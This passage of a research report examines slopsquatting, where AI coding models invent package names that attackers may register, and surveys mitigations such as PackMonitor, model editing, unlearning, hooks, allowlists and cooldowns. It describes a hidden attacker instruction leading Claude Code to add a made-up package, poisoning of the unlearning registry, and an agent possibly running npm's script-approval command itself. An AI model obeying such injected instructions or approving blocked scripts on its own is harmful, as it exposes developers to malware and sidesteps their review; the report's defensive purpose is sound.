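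The malware is well documented, but its link to language models is not. OpenSourceMalware itself says the package names may come from models or be randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes names that combine a few fixed terms with other words. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware and Stealing Data* (2026) calls the campaign typosquatting. None of these sources shows a model recommending one of the packages.

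Dependency confusion may be a better explanation. Several names look like the internal packages of a payments company, and many version numbers begin with 35, which would outrank a private package's version. The malware also contains references to Russian financial companies. This is an inference, since nobody has shown that private packages with those names exist.

The totals probably come from different ways of counting the same campaign. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) lists 789 unique packages but 865 package files, because some packages had more than one version.

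A much smaller incident fits the definition of slopsquatting more closely. Churchill (2026) reports in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* that a coding agent recommended an invented package to an engineer at the software firm Softjourn, and that an attacker had already registered its name and uploaded malicious code. The engineer noticed that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install it. But the account is second-hand, and a new package with few downloads is not necessarily malicious. Without an analysis of the package, the near miss is plausible but unconfirmed.

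### How urgent is the threat?

The table compares the cases by the four conditions for harm.

| Case | A model invented the name | An outsider could register it | The owner was hostile | Somebody installed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| react-codeshift | Very likely | Yes | No | Probably a few times |
| unused-imports | Not shown | Yes | Disputed | Probably |
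| Malware in Churilov's study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| HalluSquatting tests | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Names in llms.txt files | Perhaps some | Yes | No | Yes |
| PromptMink | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| August 2026 campaign | Not shown | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Softjourn | Reported | Reported | Reported | No |

No case made public by early December 2026 clearly meets all four conditions. There is good evidence for each one separately, and the harmless tests show that three of them can occur together. An attacker could therefore succeed by registering the right name, without any new discovery.

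Those who consider the threat urgent can also point to the low cost of an attack. Churilov's survey of five models cost about $1,160, and registering a package is free. The August campaign shows that attackers can publish hundreds of packages in two days. The lack of confirmed victims may be misleading, because somebody who discovers malware may never find out that a model suggested the package, and an investigator who sees only the package could easily record the case as typosquatting.

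Attackers have known about slopsquatting since 2023 but do not seem to have adopted it widely. A list of package names that five models share was public for six months without a visible rush to register them. Attackers may have better options, since the takeover of LiteLLM brought in far more downloads within hours than react-codeshift received in days. Most of the warnings come from companies that sell protection against malicious packages, which gives them a reason to describe uncertain cases as slopsquatting.

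Churilov's figures allow a rough estimate of the risk. About 4.4% of all the package references in the study were inventions. If the names that somebody later registered occur as often as the others, the share of references that point to a newly registered malicious package is:

share = 0.044 × (malicious registrations ÷ 2,282)

The estimate is about 19 references in a million with one malicious registration, and about 440 with 23. The true risk could be lower, because registries remove malware and not every reference leads to an installation. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out packages that attackers had registered before the models answered.

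For a single developer, either number is small compared with the chance of installing a known-vulnerable version, which agents in the Purdue study selected about once in 41 times. Across all users of coding agents, even the lower number could mean many exposed machines. The estimate also covers a period when few attackers seem to have tried slopsquatting. An attacker who registered just one widely recommended name could raise it considerably, as the 30,000 downloads of Lanyado's package suggest.

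Companies that run coding agents could measure the actual harm more directly. A company that keeps its harness's logs could compare the package names in install commands with the registries' lists of malicious packages. For each match, it could then check whether the name came from the user, a file the agent had read, or the model itself.

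## Reducing invented names inside the model

One defence against slopsquatting is to make models invent fewer package names. Researchers have tried this at four points:

- In the prompt, they add information about real packages or ask the model to check its own answer.
- While the model generates text, they change how it chooses each next token (a word or part of a word).
- In the model's stored parameters, they find the few parts that most affect invented names and alter only those.
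- In further training, they adjust the whole model with new examples.

Nearly all the tests used small open models, so the percentages below are weak evidence of what the same methods would do for Claude or GPT.

### Retrieval and self-checking

With retrieval, a search system looks for packages that fit the request and adds their names and descriptions to the prompt before the model answers. With self-refinement, the model reviews and corrects its own answer.

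Djire and colleagues compared these two methods with five ways of choosing tokens. They asked eight small models to list useful packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four languages (Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust). Without a defence, an average of 29.7% of the listed packages did not exist. Retrieval lowered this to 18.1%, the lowest in the comparison, and self-refinement lowered it to 25.6%.

Retrieval helped in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 18). Most of the failures were in JavaScript, where the average rate of invented names rose from 23.4% without retrieval to 36.1% with it. The researchers suspect that the npm search index or its settings caused this.

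In Rust, retrieval lowered Djire and colleagues' average from 38.2% to 13.3%, but Zheng and colleagues found almost no benefit. The rates for their three open models changed from 21.9% to 20.0%, from 19.3% to 18.3%, and from 20.1% to 20.4%. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Djire and colleagues asked for a list of packages, which a model can copy from the search results, while Zheng and colleagues asked for code. Zheng and colleagues also counted misused standard-library modules as errors, and a list of packages does little to correct those.

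Self-refinement depends on the model detecting its own mistakes. It worked best for Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate of invented names fell by 10 to 18 percentage points in every language. For the larger DeepSeek model, the rate in Python rose from 12.6% to 26.4%.

Both methods were more useful when the request itself contained an invented name. In that test, one or the other had the lowest rate in 29 of 32 combinations, though some of those rates were still high. Retrieval cut the Python rate of Gemma 4B, a small Google model, from 77.2% to 11.4%, but it cut the smaller DeepSeek model's Ruby rate only from 92.5% to 87.2%.

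### Choosing tokens differently

A model gives every possible next token a probability and normally picks one at random according to these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token instead. It requires no extra computation, and in the comparison by Djire and colleagues it lowered the average rate to 25.6%, as much as self-refinement did.

Nudging uses a second model's token whenever the first model is unsure. In the six models that were not from DeepSeek, the rate of invented names fell from 29.3% to 17.1%, about as much as with retrieval, but in the two DeepSeek models it rose from 30.9% to 54.9%. The average rate with nudging across all eight models was 26.5%.

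Nudging also made the lists much shorter. Across all models, it produced less than a quarter as many Python package names as ordinary generation. A short list may leave out useful packages, so Djire and colleagues also scored how well the recommendations matched packages whose descriptions fitted the task. Greedy decoding best balanced this score against the hallucination rate, followed by self-refinement and nudging, but the ranking did not include retrieval. When the models wrote complete programs, nudging sometimes damaged the code. With the larger DeepSeek model, 29% of the Rust programs contained syntax errors.

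The other three methods compare the probabilities from two models, or from early and late layers of one model, to favour tokens that reflect factual knowledge. None lowered the average, and DoLa raised it to 38.0%. All five methods rely on the model's own probabilities, and a well-formed invented name can be very probable.

### How PackMonitor blocks unlisted names

PackMonitor also intervenes in the choice of tokens, but it compares them with a list of real packages. The process described in *PackMonitor* has five steps:

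1. Before the model is used, the software turns a list of 706,618 PyPI names into an automaton, a map of which characters can follow each possible beginning of a name.
2. As the model writes, a parser looks for "pip install" inside a block of code. It leaves all other text alone.
3. After this command, the software gives a probability of zero to every token that would produce a beginning no listed name has.
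4. It allows a space or a new line only if the model has just completed a listed name.
5. The model picks from the remaining tokens, and the software repeats the check until the command ends.

The permitted tokens share the probability that the blocked ones lose:

new probability = old probability ÷ total old probability of all permitted tokens

Suppose the list contains only fpdf, fpdf2 and reportlab, and the model has written "pip install fpdf". It gives a hyphen a 60% probability, the digit 2 30%, and a new line 10%. PackMonitor blocks the hyphen because no listed name continues with one. The digit's probability rises to 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, and the new line's to 25%. The model must now name a real package, but there is still a 25% chance that it ends the name at fpdf, which is outdated.

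The guarantee of "zero package hallucinations" means that every name the model completes after "pip install" in a chat answer is on the list. It does not cover requirements files, the configuration files of automated build systems, or the full workflow of a coding agent. An agent usually sends its install commands as tool calls, so the parser would have to recognise those too. The published grammar describes only plain names after the command, without version numbers or options. A package on the list may still be unsuitable for the task, incompatible with the rest of the program or unsafe.

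Within these limits, PackMonitor's design guarantees that every recommended package is on the list, so the experiments mainly confirm that the software works. The researchers tested five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters on automatically generated requests. Without PackMonitor, 3.3% to 8.4% of the recommended packages did not exist. With it, all of them were on the list. Four of the models recommended slightly fewer packages with PackMonitor and CodeLlama recommended about 50% more, so the improvement did not come from recommending far fewer packages.

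PackMonitor made answers take 7% to 28% longer. The largest delay was 0.58 seconds, for CodeLlama, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 0.3 seconds. Building the automaton takes 4.4 seconds, so the software builds it once and then loads the saved copy in under 0.1 seconds.

The models' scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, did not change. That was almost inevitable, because the tasks involve writing functions rather than install commands, which gave PackMonitor little opportunity to intervene. A better test would check whether programs still work when PackMonitor has forced the model to choose a different package.

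### Editing a few parts of the model

PackMonitor has to run every time the model answers, whereas model editing changes the model once to make it less likely to produce the wrong name. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an editing method called BOUND and tests it on three open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

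They first collected prompts that reliably led models to invent packages. Each model answered every prompt five times, and a prompt stayed in the set if more than half of the answers contained an invented package. A name counted as real only if it was on PyPI and had at least one release from before the model's training cutoff.

BOUND then calculates a score that rises when the model prefers invented names to real ones. To find out which of the model's weight matrices (large tables of parameters) affect this score most, it computes for each matrix:

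influence = average of |gradient × weight|

The gradient measures how much the score changes if a weight changes slightly. Multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the score depends on that weight's current value. BOUND selects the five most influential matrices and attaches a small set of new parameters to each. It trains only these parameters, to make the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they were.

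Each edit used 50 prompts. On these, the average share of invented packages fell from 44.6% to 9.0%. It also fell, from 44.2% to 15.3%, on several hundred other prompts that had led the model to invent packages, so the benefit extended beyond the prompts used in the edits.

The improvement carried over less well to other tasks. The rate fell from 33.4% to 22.0% when the models wrote install commands, but only from 26.2% to 22.8% when they wrote code. Code is closer to what a coding agent writes, so the smaller reduction is more relevant to agents.

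Editing the models barely changed their coding ability. On HumanEval, first-attempt accuracy fell by about 1.4 percentage points for two models and rose by 0.6 for the third. Editing took less than two minutes on research hardware and added 731 kilobytes of parameters, compared with 14 gigabytes for a fully retrained model.

Liu and colleagues also show that a low hallucination rate can be misleading. When they retrained all of Llama 3.1's parameters on the same prompts, the model named no packages in install commands, whether invented or real. Without the part of BOUND's training that reinforces real names, one model likewise stopped recommending real packages.

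### Training the whole model to unlearn names

Ordinary further training can reduce invented names, but it can also make models much worse at coding. Researchers in the 2024 study that found the one-in-five rate trained two models on answers without invented packages. According to *PackMonitor*, this cut DeepSeek Coder's rate from 16.1% to 2.7% and CodeLlama's from 26.3% to 10.3%. But DeepSeek Coder's score on the HumanEval coding benchmark dropped from 72.6% to 45.7%, and CodeLlama's from 18.3% to 4.3%.

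Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to avoid this damage with adaptive unlearning. The model answers a set of prompts, and software looks up each package it names in a saved copy of the PyPI index. The software then divides the tokens of each answer into real package names, invented package names and everything else. Each group has its own term in the quantity that training tries to minimise:

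loss = 1.00 × loss on real names + 1.25 × loss on invented names + 1.00 × loss on other text

The first term falls when real names become more likely, and the second falls when invented names become less likely. The third keeps the rest of the text close to what the model already writes. In an early version without the third term, the model became much worse at coding.

Once a prompt no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds of training, the model rewrites it in different words and training continues on the new version. The rewording is meant to stop the model from learning only to avoid certain names after certain sentences. The rate of invented names on the test prompts stayed above 10% without rewording and fell to about 4% with six rewordings.

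In the main test, the share of packages that were invented fell from 21.2% to 2.6% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.8% to 6.1% for a 16-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's average score on four coding benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, but the larger one's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. Spracklen and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the larger model suffered because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, which scatters the training signal.

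The 88% figure was measured on 40 prompts that reworded the 20 tasks used to start training. Those 20 were chosen because their original prompts produced many invented names. The result shows that the model can handle new phrasing, but it doesn't show that the model invents fewer packages for new kinds of tasks. BOUND's test on several hundred separate prompts is stronger evidence of improvement on new tasks.

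Gradient ascent, a simpler method that only trains the model away from the invented names, cut the larger model's rate from 27.8% to 13.8% and left its coding score practically unchanged. It might be the better choice for a company that cares most about coding ability.

### What each method requires

The table gives each method's effect in its own test. The tests used different models, prompts and ways of counting, so a larger reduction doesn't mean a method is better.

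| Method | Tested by | Access needed | Share of invented packages | Cost | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Djire and colleagues | The prompt and a package search | 29.7% to 18.1% | A search and a longer prompt for each request | Update the search index |
| Self-refinement | Djire and colleagues | The prompt | 29.7% to 25.6% | Extra rounds of generation | None |
| Greedy decoding | Djire and colleagues | A generation setting | 29.7% to 25.6% | Less varied answers | None |
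| PackMonitor | *PackMonitor* | Control over token probabilities | 3.3–8.4% to 0%, after "pip install" only | Answers take 7% to 28% longer | Update the package list |
| Model editing | Liu and colleagues | The model's parameters | 44.2% to 15.3%, on new prompts | Under two minutes per edit; HumanEval changes by −1.4 to +0.6 points | Repeat for each new model |
| Adaptive unlearning | Spracklen and colleagues | The model's parameters and hardware for full training | 21.2% to 2.6% and 27.8% to 6.1% | Full training; coding average changes by +1.6 and −4.2 points | Repeat for each new model, with a checked package list |

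A developer who uses a commercial model can normally apply only the methods that work through the prompt and, if the provider offers it, the generation setting. The other methods are available to the company that runs the model, or to someone who runs an open model.

### When an attacker registers the name

PackMonitor, model editing and adaptive unlearning all count a name as real if it is in the registry, so an invented name passes once an attacker registers it. Such registrations are still uncommon. About 1% of the names that Churilov tracked were registered within six months.

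If an attacker registers an invented name, the result depends on when the method consults the registry. PackMonitor blocks the name until somebody updates its list, then permits it. An old list is therefore safer against new attacks, but it also blocks every genuine package published since the last update. The operator can avoid this trade-off by supplying a list of approved packages instead of the whole registry, though somebody then has to maintain that list.

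If a model retrieves packages from a full registry, the results could include an attacker's package, along with a description the attacker wrote. Zheng and colleagues limited their search index to the 10,000 most downloaded Rust packages, which would exclude most newly registered names.

Adaptive unlearning fails in a worse way if an attacker registers an invented name before training. The software then labels the name as real, and training makes the model more likely to recommend it. *LLM Ghostbusters* calls this oracle poisoning and warns that nothing in the process would reveal it. The paper proposes training on a copy of the registry that somebody has checked for such packages.

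The model remains less likely to write an invented name even if an attacker registers it after training. This is an advantage over a check against the live registry, which would accept the name as soon as it was registered.

Liu and colleagues' rule gives partial protection during training too, because a name that an attacker registers after the model's training cutoff still counts as invented. But training with this rule also steers the model away from good new packages, and the rule doesn't help with malicious packages that were already on PyPI before the cutoff.

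### Effects on the choice of real packages

A model that stops inventing package names may recommend popular packages more often, which would increase concentration. None of the studies of these remedies measured how evenly models spread their recommendations across real packages before and after applying them, so there is no direct evidence either way.

The methods may have different effects. A search index of the 10,000 most downloaded packages favours packages that are already popular. PackMonitor moves probability to listed names with the same beginning, which can be obscure as easily as popular.

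Adaptive unlearning has the clearest potential to narrow the range of packages a model suggests, because it reinforces the real names that the model already produces. It builds on a method that exploits model collapse, the loss of variety when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. *LLM Ghostbusters* gives an example in which the prompt requests a Python web framework, and two real packages went from almost no probability to near certainty as the invented ones disappeared. This example covers only one prompt, and the packages could differ for other prompts.

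An older experiment shows that such interventions can considerably change the range of libraries a model recommends. In *Addressing Popularity Bias in Third-Party Library Recommendations Using LLMs*, Di Sipio, Di Rocco and colleagues (2025) asked Llama models to suggest Java libraries for existing projects. They measured coverage, the share of libraries in their catalogue that the model recommended at least once.

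With example projects in the prompt and an instruction to avoid popular libraries, Llama 3 8B covered 58% of the catalogue. Coverage fell to 40% when the researchers added a penalty for popular libraries, although such a penalty would be expected to raise it. It rose to 55% when they also added further training. Di Sipio and colleagues conclude that the preference for popular libraries persisted. They did not study invented names, but researchers testing remedies for them could calculate coverage, or the concentration index, from the same answers they already use to count hallucinations.

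## Checks before installation and at the registry

Even a model trained to avoid invented names still produces some, and no change to a model stops an attacker from taking over a real package. Developers, companies and registries can therefore add checks outside the model. A check may test any of four properties of the package that an agent proposes:

- existence: the registry has a package with this name
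- identity: it is the package that the agent or developer had in mind
- safety: its code does no harm
- permission: this project or company allows it

A package can pass one test and fail another. In the invoice example, fpdf exists but is the wrong package, because the agent's code needs fpdf2. The outer packages in the PromptMink campaign existed and offered the functions the agent was looking for, but they brought in malware. A firm that already uses WeasyPrint may refuse fpdf2 because it doesn't want to maintain two PDF libraries.

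### What a registry lookup misses

The usual advice against slopsquatting is to look a package up in the registry before installing it. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, looked up four names that Raj and Sahu had given as examples of hallucinations and found that PyPI had a package under all four on 2 September 2026.

| Name | What PyPI had | What the developer probably wanted |
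|---|---|---|
| pil | A long-dormant package | Pillow |
| faiss | A single release from April 2019 | faiss-cpu |
| tabula | A formatter for text tables, last updated in 2012 | tabula-py, which extracts tables from PDFs |
| haystack | A tool for searching a program's memory, last updated in 2017 | haystack-ai, a framework for language-model applications |

These packages exist, so choosing one is a case of mistaken identity rather than a hallucination as defined earlier. A lookup cannot detect this mistake. It would also miss an invented name that an attacker had already registered, and for this reason Park warned in 2025 that looking names up on PyPI could create a false sense of security.

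A lookup can also raise a false alarm. In a month of transcripts from his own coding agents, Schipper found 121 install commands with 34 different package names. The only name missing from the registries belonged to a package he had written and linked locally but not published. A first, crude version of the search script had also picked up ordinary words next to "install", including "installation" and "both", and the registries had packages under those names too. Schipper notes that 34 names from one developer can illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is.

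The lookup is still worth automating. It takes almost no time or compute, and for now it would stop nearly all invented package names, because people have registered very few of them.

### Instructions and hooks

The easiest way to influence an agent's choice of packages is to give it written instructions. The *Security-Focused Guide for AI Code Assistant Instructions* (OpenSSF, 2025) includes sample text that developers can copy into an agent's instruction file to ask it to use popular, trusted libraries, avoid obscure dependencies where a well-known package would do, and prefer the latest stable release. The sample text includes the sentence "Do not add dependencies that may be malicious or hallucinated."

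A model cannot reliably follow that instruction, because it often fails to recognise package names it has invented. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a similar instruction to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped GPT-5.4 and did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenSSF says its recommendations rest on expert opinion and the literature, and invites people to experiment. The advice on popular libraries is probably easier to follow, but it would also strengthen the defaults many projects already share.

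The harness runs a hook automatically before a tool call, so the check doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. In Claude Code, the hook receives the command or file edit that the model has requested. If the hook blocks the call, Claude Code cancels it and gives the model the reason, so that the model can try something else. Anthropic's guide includes a hook that blocks the agent's edits to package-lock.json. If the hook doesn't block a call, the call must still go through the normal permission process, according to Anthropic's reference documentation.

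Developers can program any check into the hook. YUL, which corrected most of the stale versions in its authors' tests, also rejects names that are missing from the registry. Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a made-up Java package without looking it up first, as an attacker's hidden instruction might. Claude Code complied, but YUL blocked its edit to the manifest. The same paper describes an earlier hook by Bagmar and Saraf, which rejects pip install commands that name a misspelled, non-existent, untrusted or known-vulnerable package. It caught 10 of their 11 attack scenarios.

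Bagmar and Saraf's hook reads only install commands, so it misses package names that the agent writes directly into a manifest. YUL reads both install commands and manifests, but only in formats it can parse. Some Python projects build their dependency list with code in setup.py, and no hook can work out every such list without running the code. A hook could also miss an install command inside a script that the agent writes and later runs. Developers can close some of these gaps by keeping dependencies in a plain list.

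### Approved lists and private registries

With an approved list, someone decides which packages a project may use, and the harness or package manager blocks the rest. If that person has checked each package properly, the list also establishes that the packages exist and are the intended ones, and to some extent that they are safe. *Package security defenses for AI agents* (Nesbitt, 2026) recommends limiting agents to approved registries and name prefixes, much as companies already do in their automated build systems to prevent dependency confusion.

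Companies often enforce such a list through a private registry, which holds their own packages and copies of approved public ones. The protection depends on how they configure the registry. If it automatically fetches any missing package from PyPI or npm, it is only a cache and would fetch an attacker's package too. If it searches several sources, it is also open to dependency confusion. Nesbitt points out that one badly written npm or pip configuration file is enough to cause this.

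The package manager can reduce the danger by recording where each package came from. pnpm lets a project tie a package to a named registry and records that registry in the lockfile, according to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. Another registry then cannot supply a package with the same name and version without being noticed.

A list of approved package names doesn't distinguish between a package's releases. If a company's list included LiteLLM in March 2026, it would have allowed the malicious releases. A list of exact versions would have blocked them, but someone then has to approve every update, including urgent fixes.

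### Limiting what an installed package can do

A lockfile keeps a project on versions it already uses. Nesbitt advises agents to install exactly what the lockfile contains and to regenerate the file only when asked. When a task needs a new package, the agent should show the proposed lockfile change for review before it installs anything. This protects existing dependencies from a bad new release, but it does not help if the first version that enters the lockfile is already malicious.

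Security scanners often read lockfiles to find vulnerable packages, but this can fail without warning. pnpm's lockfile can now contain two documents. If a scanner reads only the first one, it reports that the project has no dependencies and therefore no vulnerabilities.

Package managers increasingly block install scripts. pnpm switched them off by default in January 2025 and npm followed 18 months later, according to dates the blogger Stéphane Robert found in npm's records. The npm change also covers packages that have no explicit script but compile C or C++ code during installation. npm also no longer installs dependencies directly from Git repositories unless the project allows it. GitHub explained that a configuration file in such a repository could replace the Git program and so run code even when scripts were off.

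A package that a developer has approved can still run its script, and a later release of the same package might be compromised. According to npm's documentation, global installations and one-off npx commands need a separate setting because they have no package.json to record approvals. npm skips unapproved scripts and lists them at the end of the installation. A coding agent may read that list and run the approval command itself, though a reviewer could notice the approval in package.json. Blocking scripts mostly delays harmful code until the program loads the package.

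An isolated environment limits the damage when the code does run. Nesbitt suggests giving the agent network access while it downloads packages, then running the program without network access, passwords or access keys. Park recommends a temporary container, a closed-off environment that the system deletes after each run and that allows outgoing connections only to approved addresses. A malicious package there would have little to steal and no way to send it out.

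But isolation doesn't reveal that a package is malicious. If the tests pass, the package goes into the finished program and later runs on the company's servers, which usually need real credentials and network access.

### Malware databases and cooldowns

Some tools, such as Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, run in front of the package manager and block the installation of any package listed in a malware database. They are easy to use and rarely hold up ordinary work, but they miss malware that nobody has yet discovered and recorded. A company should also repeat the check after installation, since a package that was unlisted when an agent installed it may appear in the database a month later. Nesbitt notes that agents seldom revisit dependencies they have added.

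With a cooldown, the package manager skips any release that has been public for less than a set time and picks an older one. This gives other people time to discover that a new release is malicious. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) relies mainly on William Woodruff's review of ten supply chain attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity of less than a week. A seven-day cooldown would have kept most of the ten from reaching users. A one-day cooldown would have been enough to block the malicious releases of LiteLLM and telnyx, which were available for only a few hours.

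The axios attack shows why a cooldown has to apply to each release and to transitive dependencies. According to *npm's defaults are bad*, the attacker published a harmless version of a new package, waited 18 hours, and published a second version with the malware. The compromised axios release then pulled in that second version as a dependency. The first version gave the package a short history, but the second was new, so a one-day cooldown would have blocked it.

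Since version 11, released in April 2026, pnpm has by default blocked releases less than a day old, a delay called a cooldown. npm, Yarn, Bun, pip, uv and Poetry also offer one. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, waits three days by default. When Nesbitt last updated the survey, developers were still discussing the feature for Go, the PHP tool Composer and Dart, and Nesbitt had found no discussion of it for the Java tools Maven and Gradle. Projects in those languages can delay automated updates through Dependabot or a similar tool, but an agent that runs an update command itself can still install a release published minutes earlier.

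Tools can also get a release's age wrong. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot uses the date of the commit that the release points to. A release that an attacker published yesterday would pass a seven-day cooldown if its commit was dated 100 days ago.

Cooldowns are probably less effective against slopsquatting than against the takeover of a popular package. An attacker can register an invented name and wait a month for a model to recommend it. Few people install the package in the meantime, so somebody is less likely to notice the malware. Automated scanners might still find it, since they examine most new packages.

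### The newest release or an older one

Cooldowns conflict with the advice to install the latest release. OpenSSF recommends the latest stable version because it contains the most fixes, and YUL enforces this. Sharma and colleagues cite research in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security problems. This is a correlation, and poor maintenance may cause both. But attackers do exploit known flaws, and a project that waits a week before installing each update stays exposed for a week longer to the flaws that update fixes.

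Tools differ widely in how long they wait. Microsoft's code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours, while the security company Snyk holds back its automatic upgrade proposals for 21 days. Nesbitt suggests one to three days for agents. In an article that pnpm (2025) published about a newsroom's defences, the team says it had to unlearn the idea that "newest is best". The team's configuration allows exceptions, so one exact version with a critical fix can skip the wait.

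Several tools make such exceptions automatically. For security updates, Dependabot ignores its own cooldown and switches off those of pnpm and Yarn. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the wait when the version a project uses has a published security warning or its maintainer has withdrawn it. Rust's Cargo, in its experimental version, instead has the developer request one exact release. Cargo records that choice in the lockfile, so there is no list of exceptions to clean up.

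Suppose a PDF library released version 3.1 three months ago, 3.2 twelve days ago and 3.3 yesterday. With a seven-day cooldown, an agent would install 3.2. If there is a security warning about a serious flaw in 3.2 that 3.3 fixes, the exception lets the agent install 3.3. The current version of YUL would require 3.3 in both cases. A combined tool could find the newest release that has passed the cooldown, then check whether a warning applies to it.

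The exception that lets security fixes skip a cooldown should depend on a warning from a trusted database, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. But maintainers sometimes fix a flaw before anyone publishes a warning, and projects with a cooldown will still have to wait for that fix.

### What a person can add

People are better placed than software to judge identity and permission, because they know what the project needs. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, tells developers to check a package's page, downloads, maintainers and creation date. It recommends being suspicious of packages that are less than 30 days old, or whose only maintainer has published nothing else. The engineer at Softjourn reportedly avoided a suspicious package by noticing these details.

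But reviewers have to notice that a new package has been added. OWASP warns that people who concentrate on the change they asked for overlook edits to other files, such as lockfiles. It calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work, though it gives no data. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests, so asking them to approve every command is unlikely to help much. A request that appears only for new packages, and shows their age and purpose, would give the reviewer a clearer decision.

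### Four proposed packages

The table shows how each of these controls, on its own, would handle four proposals. The malicious package in the third column has been public for two days.

| Control | Unregistered invented name | New malicious package | Old package with the wrong purpose | Popular package, latest release compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup in a hook | Stops it | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through |
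| Approved list of names | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it unless approved by mistake | Lets it through |
| Lockfile | No effect | No effect | No effect | Keeps the old release if already in use |
| Blocked install scripts | No effect | Delay its code | No effect | Delay its code |
| Isolated environment | No effect | Limits theft | No effect | Limits theft |
| Malware database | No effect | Stops it once listed | No effect | Stops it once listed |
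| Seven-day cooldown | No effect | Stops it for five more days | No effect | Selects an older release |
| Human review | Likely to catch it | May catch it | May catch it | Unlikely to catch it |

A package with an unregistered name cannot be installed under any of these controls. Catching the name early still matters, because it might otherwise stay in a manifest until an attacker registers it. Nesbitt also recommends logging failed installations, since each one may reveal a name that a model invented.

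The approved list is the only automatic control that stops the old package with the wrong purpose. This package is usually the least dangerous of the four, and an agent that runs its own code will probably find the mistake when the functions it needs are missing. By contrast, the compromised popular package exists, is the one the agent wanted, and may well have the company's approval. The remaining defences are waiting before installing new releases and limiting what the package can access.

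### False alarms when mistakes are rare

Some detectors try to recognise a suspicious package from its name, age or description. Their usefulness depends heavily on how common the problem is. Suppose agents propose 10,000 packages and 20 of the names are inventions. A detector catches 95% of the inventions and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine packages:

- correct alarms: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- false alarms: 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200

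Only 19 of about 219 alarms are correct, or 9%. If a developer spends five minutes on each, the team needs about 18 hours to find 19 names. In general:

share of correct alarms = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of proposals that are inventions, s is the share of inventions that the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine packages that it wrongly flags. Half of the alarms would be correct if f fell from 2% to about 0.2%. If inventions made up 4.4% of proposals, as in Churilov's test of models without tools, 69% of the alarms would be correct with no change to the detector.

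A registry lookup already finds unregistered names with very few false alarms. A statistical detector is mainly useful for malicious packages that exist, which are even rarer. The higher of the two estimates based on Churilov's data was about 4.4 in 10,000 references. At that rate, the same detector would raise about four correct alarms and 200 false ones per 10,000.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) presents a detector that estimates the probability that an import is hallucinated, instead of giving a yes or no. If a name is missing from PyPI, the detector starts at 98%. If the package exists but is less than 180 days old, it checks for warning signs. A package with only one release gets 40%, one with no named author gets 30%, and one with little or no description gets 25%. When several signs apply, the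 detector uses the highest figure. A company could send everything above 20% to a person for review and block everything above 90%.

The starting figures for existing packages are engineering judgements, which the detector revises as people review its alarms. The 30% works as if reviewers had already seen three correct alarms and seven false ones:

3 ÷ (3 + 7) = 30%

One more false alarm lowers the estimate to 3 ÷ 11, or 27%, and 20 would lower it to 3 ÷ 30, or 10% (the paper says about 13%, which doesn't match its own formula). These updates make the estimate more accurate, but they also make rare attacks easier to miss. After six false alarms in a row, the estimate falls to 3 ÷ 16, or 19%, below the 20% threshold for review. The detector would then stop showing people packages whose only warning sign is a missing author, although one of them could still be malicious. A company would have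 to set the threshold based on how much harm a missed package could do, as well as how likely it is to be malicious.

Hillah and colleagues tested the detector on 1,734 Python programs written by six models. On 189 realistic tasks, the models invented almost no packages, after the researchers accounted for import names that differ from package names. On another 100 prompts, which asked for obscure or made-up libraries, the warning signs produced ten alarms that a registry lookup would not have raised. All ten were about two real packages, neither of which had an entry in OSV, a public database that includes malicious packages.

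This test cannot show that the detector finds malware. Hillah and colleagues say that both packages may be legitimate. Their statistical test found a significant difference between the number of alarms from the detector and from a plain lookup, but this doesn't show that the extra alarms were correct. Six of the ten also came from the same prompt, which every model answered by importing the same package. The lookup part was bound to do well because the researchers used the same kind of lookup to decide which names counted as hallucinations.

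### What registries can and cannot do

Registries can protect every user, including those who don't know about slopsquatting. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats names that differ only in capital letters, hyphens, underscores or dots as the same. These rules blocked more than half of the shared invented names that Churilov reported to PyPI. npm rejects names that break its format, reserves each scope for its owner, and can hold the name of a removed malicious package with a placeholder. Placeholders help because models still suggest the names of removed packages.

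A registry could also apply a cooldown for everyone. gem.coop, a community-run server for Ruby packages, offers a version of its index that holds back new releases for 48 hours. To use it, developers only have to change the address they install from.

Other measures make it harder to take over a genuine package. From around January 2027, GitHub plans to stop npm access tokens that bypass two-factor authentication from publishing releases directly. These tokens will only be able to prepare a release, which a person must approve. Maintainers can instead use trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a build system they have registered. A stolen token would then be much less useful, although an attacker who controlled the build system could still publish. pnpm can also be set to refuse a release if the evidence of who published it is weaker than for earlier releases.

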